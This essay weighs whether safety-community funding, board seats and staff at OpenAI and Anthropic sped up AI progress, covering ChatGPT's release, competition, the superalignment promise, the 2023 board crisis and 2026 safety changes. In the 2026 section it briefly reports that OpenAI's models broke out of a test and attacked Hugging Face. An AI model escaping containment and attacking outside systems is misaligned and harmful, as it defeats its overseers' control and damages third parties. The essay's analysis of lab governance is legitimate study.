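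Karnofsky then gave two ways of thinking about the investment boom. ChatGPT may have created as much excitement as investors could act on, so that only time limited how quickly money and people arrived afterward. In that case, an earlier release brings the whole boom forward. Alternatively, investors may respond to what the best public AI can do, in which case ChatGPT's release date matters little as long as GPT-4 comes out when it did, with the same abilities. He guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. He added that an earlier ChatGPT also got policymakers' attention earlier, which offsets some of the harm if one hopes that they will slow AI down.

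The two also disagreed about whether a careful lab would oppose regulation. The commenter argued that it would end up opposing any rule that slowed progress substantially, because it has to attract investors and staff, which is hard for a company that loudly says everyone should slow down. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since a rule that applies to every company need not hurt any one of them, and large companies in other industries have supported regulation that slowed them down.

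He thought a change in circumstances mattered more than all these points. In mid-2022 he had been much more negative about a careful lab because of the acceleration the commenter described. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more lab would add much less acceleration. He said he remained ambivalent.

This is a reasonable defence of someone who joined Anthropic in 2023. It is a weaker defence of the company's founders and funders, who acted when, by Karnofsky's own account, the harm from doing so was greater. Most of Anthropic's early money from the safety community had arrived by mid-2022.

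### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Anthropic had no public product when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to customers only in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic was therefore following something like Karnofsky's rule, and if the commenter is right about ChatGPT, OpenAI was reacting to a competitor that had not yet released a product.

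OpenAI seems to have gone faster because of Anthropic. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. According to three people who were at OpenAI, its leaders then told employees that they would have to launch a chatbot within weeks.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a different account from a February 2023 Forbes report. According to the report, OpenAI shelved its chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. It reversed that decision in November because those products had not caught on inside the company and because tools such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that August, had caused a boom in AI. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner because of what other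 companies were doing. But if Stable Diffusion would have been enough to prompt the release, Anthropic's absence might not have delayed ChatGPT at all.

There is also a limit to how much rivals could have sped up ChatGPT's release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then tested it for several months. Karnofsky's impression from press reports was that OpenAI rushed out features it would otherwise have released with GPT-4. If so, rivals brought the chatbot's release forward by about 15 weeks, from 14 March 2023 to 30 November 2022. That is close to the bottom of the commenter's range, but this estimate is only for the release of a product.

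The effect on powerful AI should be smaller. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, the higher of the two in his argument with Christiano, was for a world in which OpenAI never released ChatGPT. Releasing it 15 weeks late should matter less, so even on his figures, the timing of ChatGPT alone can hardly account for the commenter's 3 to 5 months. Most of the rest would have to come from GPT-4, and there is little sign that Anthropic made OpenAI release that model months early. OpenAI had it for over half a year before releasing it to the public.

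OpenAI took about six months to match the 100,000 tokens, announcing a version of GPT-4 in November 2023 that could read 128,000. The commenter was right that OpenAI would respond, though it did not appear to panic.

My best guess is that Anthropic's effect on its rivals up to mid-2023 brought powerful AI closer by between a few days and two months. The lower end applies if other competitors would have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT at about the same time. The upper end applies if Anthropic was the deciding reason for the release and ChatGPT caused most of the boom that followed.

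### Companies that want to win

In the July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether the other companies might feel less pressure and so take fewer risks if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky answered that progress would slow, but mostly because some people who now work on capabilities would stop. The remaining companies would also find it easier to recruit people who wanted to be at the frontier.

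He also rejected the "what if everyone did that?" test as a reason to drop out. He told Wiblin that the test works for littering, where people face the same decision for similar reasons, but not for AI, because his decision to leave the race has little or no connection to the decisions of people who don't believe in the danger.

Karnofsky is convincing that such people would not leave the race just because he did. But that does not show that they would go almost as fast without a rival. A company that wants to win for the sake of being first has less reason to hurry when nobody is close behind it, while one that wants to win for the money or the technology will hurry anyway.

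Competition has driven some of the labs' decisions but not all of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 before any competitor had a popular chatbot, because its leaders believed scaling would work and could pay for it. Google had the same technology but held it back until a rival threatened its business. From 2020 to 2023, at least, rivals seem to have affected when companies released their models more than how fast they did research. But releases also affect research, because they bring in revenue and investment for the next model.

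Rivals can also affect how much care a lab takes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

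Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 had contained a similar exception. If a rival was about to build a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little extra risk. This is the replaceability argument applied to safeguards in place of money. The argument may be sound for each lab that uses it, but if several labs adopt the same exception, the least careful company at the frontier can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues described much the same process, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the rest.

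Karnofsky's rule about releases has not lasted either. In 2023 he said that a careful lab need not speed up AI much, because it would not release anything more advanced than its rivals had. In 2025 he told Wiblin that many people thought Anthropic had the best AI models in the world. He meant this as evidence that a lab could be competitive and still put safety first, which he had not been sure of a few years earlier. But a lab can't have the best public models without releasing something more advanced than its rivals have.

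### Whether incumbents can keep others out

Altman thought that OpenAI could influence the number of competitors, whereas people who say that another company would have taken Anthropic's or OpenAI's place usually treat that number as a result of market conditions. On 1 October 2022, he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison reproduced it in July 2026.

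Altman gave the board two reasons for such a release. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". By that logic, an investor who might pay $50 million to train a model like GPT-3 won't if anyone can download one for free.

The email shows what Altman hoped for, but not that the plan would have worked. He also had a reason to present the plan this way, since some board members worried about the spread of powerful AI and might have disliked giving a model away. OpenAI then released no open language model until August 2025. Two months after the email, it released ChatGPT, which had the opposite effect on funding. In June 2023, Mistral raised about $113 million when it was a few weeks old, and Inflection raised $1.3 billion.

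The plan seems to conflict with Hoffman's claim that OpenAI created competitors by sharing its work, but each could be right about a different kind of sharing. Giving away a two-year-old model takes customers from a weak newcomer, while publishing a paper that explains how to build the next model helps a strong one.

If Altman was even partly right, the number of labs in a race depends on what the existing ones do, and a contribution to one lab can raise or lower it. A lab with more money could give away an older model and leave less room for others, or it could have a great success and attract many new competitors. The second has happened more often. Fear of Google's DeepMind helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI after a quarrel, and Musk started xAI out of anger at what OpenAI had become. Someone who helps found a lab should therefore count, as part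 of their effect, some share of the labs later started by people who leave it or want to beat it, though that share is very hard to estimate and shrinks with each new lab in the chain.

### How to read a short lead

One way to estimate how much a lab matters is to see how far behind the next one is. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company clearly matched it for about a year. Since then several companies have held the lead, often for only a few months. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that models anyone can download had lagged the best models by about three months on average.

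A lab that is three months behind the leader might have taken much longer than that to reach the same point without a leader to follow. Labs that are behind read the leader's papers, hire its staff, and sometimes train their own models on its models' outputs. They also know from its success that an expensive experiment is worth trying. Removing the leader would therefore delay progress by at least three months, and possibly by much more, so a short gap between labs doesn't show that no single lab now matters much to the speed of AI.

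A short lead is also bad for safety. In the public version of the race model, the leader's precautions depend only on the size of its lead. A lab with a year's lead could spend six months on tests and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. So if the small gaps between labs show that each is replaceable, they also mean that each can take very few precautions without falling behind, unless its rivals are cautious too. A safety-minded lab that has caught up with the leaders has helped to make those gaps small.

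## What access to the labs achieved, and whether it outweighed the cost

If engagement sped up the labs even slightly, the case for it depends on what the access achieved. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is the clearest test, because Open Philanthropy's main reason for the 2017 grant was the partnership with OpenAI rather than the research the grant would fund.

### Four years on OpenAI's board

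Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic, which gave him a conflict of interest. The safety community lost this seat partly because some of its members had started a competing lab. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, and some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her.

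In 2023 a forum user asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence. Moskovitz answered that he wasn't sure what anyone could legally share, and that it is hard to show what difference one director makes to any board. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another user remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that Karnofsky's board seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prohibited describing them.

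This is thin evidence. Directors often influence decisions by asking questions before a vote, and a chief executive who drops a plan because he expects an objection leaves no record of it. Karnofsky was also one of nine directors in his last year, and another director might have raised the same objections. Confidentiality skews the public evidence too, because a supporter can say the seat did some good without giving details, but anyone who knows of a meeting where Karnofsky lost the argument has to keep quiet.

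OpenAI's contracts also discouraged former staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. When asked about such agreements in 2022, after he had left the board, Karnofsky replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and hadn't signed one himself. But the partnership was meant partly to provide information, and critics reasonably asked why someone with his contacts had not found out.

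Karnofsky's influence is most likely to show in the for-profit arm that OpenAI set up in 2019, while he was a director. It capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said he used to be very keen on unusual governance structures, because little else in the field seemed solid and a company that can put something ahead of profit is worth having. He probably argued for these terms. But OpenAI's founders, who had just refused to give Musk control, had their own reasons to limit investors' power.

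### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking. This test is easy to pass, because a change in either would count. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he has become less positive about clever governance structures after seeing that they can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. That is a change in thinking, but a funder could have learned the same thing from news coverage. Moskovitz's general remarks are still the fullest public answer on whether the partnership changed OpenAI's activities.

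Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups. OpenAI's lead was clearer than most people would have predicted in 2017, so Open Philanthropy chose its lab well. But that success also makes any acceleration more harmful, since speeding up a lab that never caught up with the leaders would have mattered little.

The partnership did badly on the remaining question, how closely OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. Amodei and Christiano, the two technical advisers who had worked at OpenAI, had both left by early 2021. Open Philanthropy had also lost most of its bargaining power, because by the end of the three-year term OpenAI had a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft and little need for another $10 million a year.

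### Karnofsky's verdict, and a worse company in OpenAI's place

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), released five weeks after ChatGPT, Karnofsky said that OpenAI had set some important precedents, and he did not accept that it was a negative force. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from the company, since much of the grant's purpose was to let its funder take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

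The Dwarkesh Podcast transcript garbles Karnofsky's overall rating of the grant. In it, he does not look back on the grant "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones." The most natural reading puts it in the middle of Open Philanthropy's record, but he may have meant that it was one of the better ones. Nick Laing read the passage on the forum and concluded that Karnofsky was very uncertain whether the grant had done good. Karnofsky was also not a neutral judge, because his wife had shares in OpenAI, a fact he at first left out of one of his forum posts.

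In the same interview, he guessed that another company in OpenAI's place would have cared less about the risks. This is a second form of the replaceability argument, in which OpenAI's existence is itself a benefit because its substitute, like George's zealous rival, would have been worse.

The guess about a worse company does little to justify the grant, however. OpenAI would have existed without the $30 million, as Moskovitz insists, so refusing the grant would not have left a worse company in its place. Someone who defends the grant with both claims is comparing it with two different worlds, one with OpenAI and one without. A worse company could still matter if OpenAI, with less money, had fallen behind and a careless rival had taken the lead. But that would mean the money affected OpenAI's speed, which defenders of the grant usually deny.

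The replaceability argument is more relevant as a defence of founding OpenAI, though it depends on who would have led instead. Meta and xAI have shown less interest in catastrophic risk than OpenAI has. But DeepMind was the leading lab in 2017, and one of its founders had written about the dangers in his doctoral thesis. OpenAI's concern about risk also came partly from people who later left, such as Amodei's group.

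### The promise of 20%

In a comment on Remmelt's post, Greenblatt called the grant quite likely Open Philanthropy's best and cited a greater emphasis on alignment at OpenAI as an example of the influence it had bought. That day, 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Within hours, one participant in the discussion wrote that the grant seemed to have worked.

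Four months later another participant pointed out how much the words "so far" weakened the promise. The computing used to train leading models was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that pace, it would be 4.2⁴, or about 311, times as large by 2027, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06% of it. OpenAI's total probably grew more slowly, but the promised share would still have shrunk quickly.

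OpenAI did not keep even the smaller promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had fallen behind new products, and joined Anthropic.

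The safety community probably did influence the promise. Leike had worked on the problem for years, and no other large lab made a similar promise. The team also published useful research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. But Karnofsky had been off the board for almost two years by then, so most of the credit belongs to the staff. The way the promise failed also fits the earlier suspicion that outsiders can change a lab's safety practices only where the changes barely slow it down. OpenAI could keep a small alignment team without much delay, but giving up a fifth of its computers would have held up its products.

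### The board against the staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power, the power to dismiss the chief executive. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They were Toner, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Tasha McCauley, who also had ties to effective altruism. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days, Altman was back, and Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board.

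The safety-minded directors clearly mattered to Altman's removal. If an ally of his had held Toner's seat, only three of the six directors would have voted to remove him, one short of a majority. It is less clear how much the 2017 grant contributed, since Toner might have joined the board even if Karnofsky had never sat on it.

Members of the safety community still disagree about how to judge the episode. In one forum argument, a critic of the grant said the board's failure to keep Altman out proved that the seat had achieved little. Another participant answered that prediction markets had, for a time, given him a substantial chance of staying out, and that if he had, people who wanted him gone would now call the grant a success. The critic replied that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI far better than the bettors did and so should have foreseen more. A third participant thought the mistake was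 losing the seats rather than buying one. About half the board had seemed safety-minded at the start of 2023, and a year later none of its members did.

The defender is right that a reasonable gamble can lose, but the odds of this one had been getting worse for years. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders, and its board could probably have replaced its leader without a revolt. By 2023 employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft supplied its computers and was ready to hire its staff. The directors still had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the people they needed to keep the company running sided with him. Open Philanthropy had hoped that a close relationship would be most useful if powerful AI came soon. But the board was least able to act once powerful AI looked close, because that was also when OpenAI became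 valuable.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's next dispute over control ended better for its critics. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who approved a revised version that October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint the company's directors and owns 26% of its shares. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, that stake accounts for much of the foundation's roughly $130 billion value, which is largely on paper.

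This control may not be very independent. Inside Philanthropy points out that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission. If the company wants to release a model that the foundation ought to stop, mostly the same people will decide for both.

The safety community helped to keep the nonprofit in control, but largely from outside the company. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on safety, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to its mission. Other former staff signed an open letter to the attorneys general. They could all speak with authority about what OpenAI had promised its recruits because they had worked there, which was an unplanned benefit of engagement. However, the attorneys general had legal duties to protect charitable assets and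 might have objected anyway, and Musk was pressing the same point in his lawsuit for his own reasons.

### Safety commitments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly did this only weeks after its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

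OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told reporters that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now each handle one kind of risk, as Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The disagreement is partly about whether to call that a team. Constantin thought the important change was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

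OpenAI's recent safety work seems to owe little to the 2017 partnership. The company still tests for biological and cyber risks, but by 2026 it had other reasons to do so, such as state law, business customers and the behaviour of its own models. Axios reported that it also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after an attack that would have alarmed any company. Safety work has become easier to replace, much as funding has. Defenders of the partnership discount its harm because the labs would have raced anyway, so by the same reasoning the safety community should now get less credit for safety work that a lab would do anyway.

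Karnofsky has become doubtful about sending people to the labs that seem to need them most. He told 80,000 Hours that those who had tried it seemed disappointed with how it had gone. He would send eight or nine in ten safety-minded recruits to the most responsible company and only one or two elsewhere. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so this advice benefits his employer, but the departures from OpenAI support it.

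Members of the safety community ran Anthropic, so they did not have to persuade anyone else there. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and DeepMind did so the following spring. This is the best example of rivals copying a careful lab's practices, as Karnofsky had hoped they would.

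But in February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its central promise, which was to stop developing models when it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's founders were still in charge, so the loss of safety-minded leaders can't explain the change, as it might at OpenAI. Competition is the likelier explanation. If people who fear catastrophe and control a whole company couldn't keep such a promise, one director at OpenAI was unlikely to make that company keep one.

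Part of the policy survives in the California law, supported by Anthropic, that requires companies to publish safety protocols. The law does not make anyone pause, but a company can't escape it by rewriting its own policy. Legislators could have thought of this rule without help from a friendly lab, although it was probably easier to pass because the leading companies were already publishing such documents.

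### How many days 5% more alignment is worth

These results justified the grant only if they outweighed any acceleration it caused. Laing worried in 2023 that the grant would be strongly harmful if it had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race. Greenblatt replied that making the race 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be "an amazingly good trade", though he added that the verdict depended heavily on the exact figures and that the true speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. Laing liked the argument. His instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the 5% did good, but he was so unsure that a decent counterargument could have changed his mind.

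The percentages are easier to judge as lengths of time. Suppose powerful AI would have arrived 10 or 20 years after the grant. For the last column of the table, suppose also that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, which is an invented figure.

| Speed-up | Time lost over 10 years | Time lost over 20 years | Added risk over 10 years, in percentage points |
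|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 53 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 days | 7.3 days | 0.02 |
| 1% | 37 days | 73 days | 0.2 |

At 53 minutes, almost any benefit would justify the grant. At Laing's 0.1%, the result depends on what "5% more focused" means. In a lab of 100 people, about the size of OpenAI in early 2020, with ten working on alignment, the grant would have added half a person if it increased alignment work by 5%, or five people if it moved 5% of the whole lab's effort to alignment.

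Suppose that going from ten people to twenty would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that smaller additions would help in proportion. Adding half a person would then cut it by 0.05 points, as much as nine days of preparation would. Adding five people would cut it by 0.5 points, as much as three months would. The two readings of the phrase therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Neither estimate accounts for how useful alignment research is inside a company that also builds more powerful models, which Laing said his answer depended on.

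These figures also depend on the extra focus being permanent, but OpenAI's alignment teams have broken up more than once. If the extra focus lasted for four of the ten years, half a person would be worth 0.02 points, which would exactly cancel Laing's 0.1% speed-up. Five people would be worth 0.2 points, which would cancel a 1% speed-up.

The speed-up may well have been in this range. If other funders would have replaced three quarters of the grant money, it probably brought OpenAI's results forward by about five weeks. If a tenth of that head start carried over to the wider field, powerful AI will arrive three and a half days sooner, a speed-up of roughly 0.1% over ten years. A speed-up of only 0.001% would mean that just a thousandth of the head start carried over.

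The grant's effect on recruitment could matter much more. If the grant was responsible for a tenth of the speed-up that Greenblatt attributes to safety-minded staff, it sped up progress by about 0.5% to 3% over ten years. Five extra alignment researchers for four years would outweigh the lower figure but not the higher one. Greenblatt thought having these people at OpenAI was probably good on balance, but only because of their influence and safety work. He did not think their capabilities work was good in itself.

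The dollar cost matters less. One critic estimated that $30 million could have paid for a group the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or four years at its 2020 budget, but Open Philanthropy could have afforded to fund such a group as well.

The answer therefore depends on how much alignment work the board seat added, and for how long. The public evidence fits an estimate of half a person's work better than five people's, because Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI to argue for such work. On these numbers, half a person working for four years would roughly offset the money's effect on speed, but not a noticeable effect on recruitment. OpenAI could help narrow this down by publishing how many people worked on alignment in each year since 2017, without any director having to reveal what happened in a board meeting.
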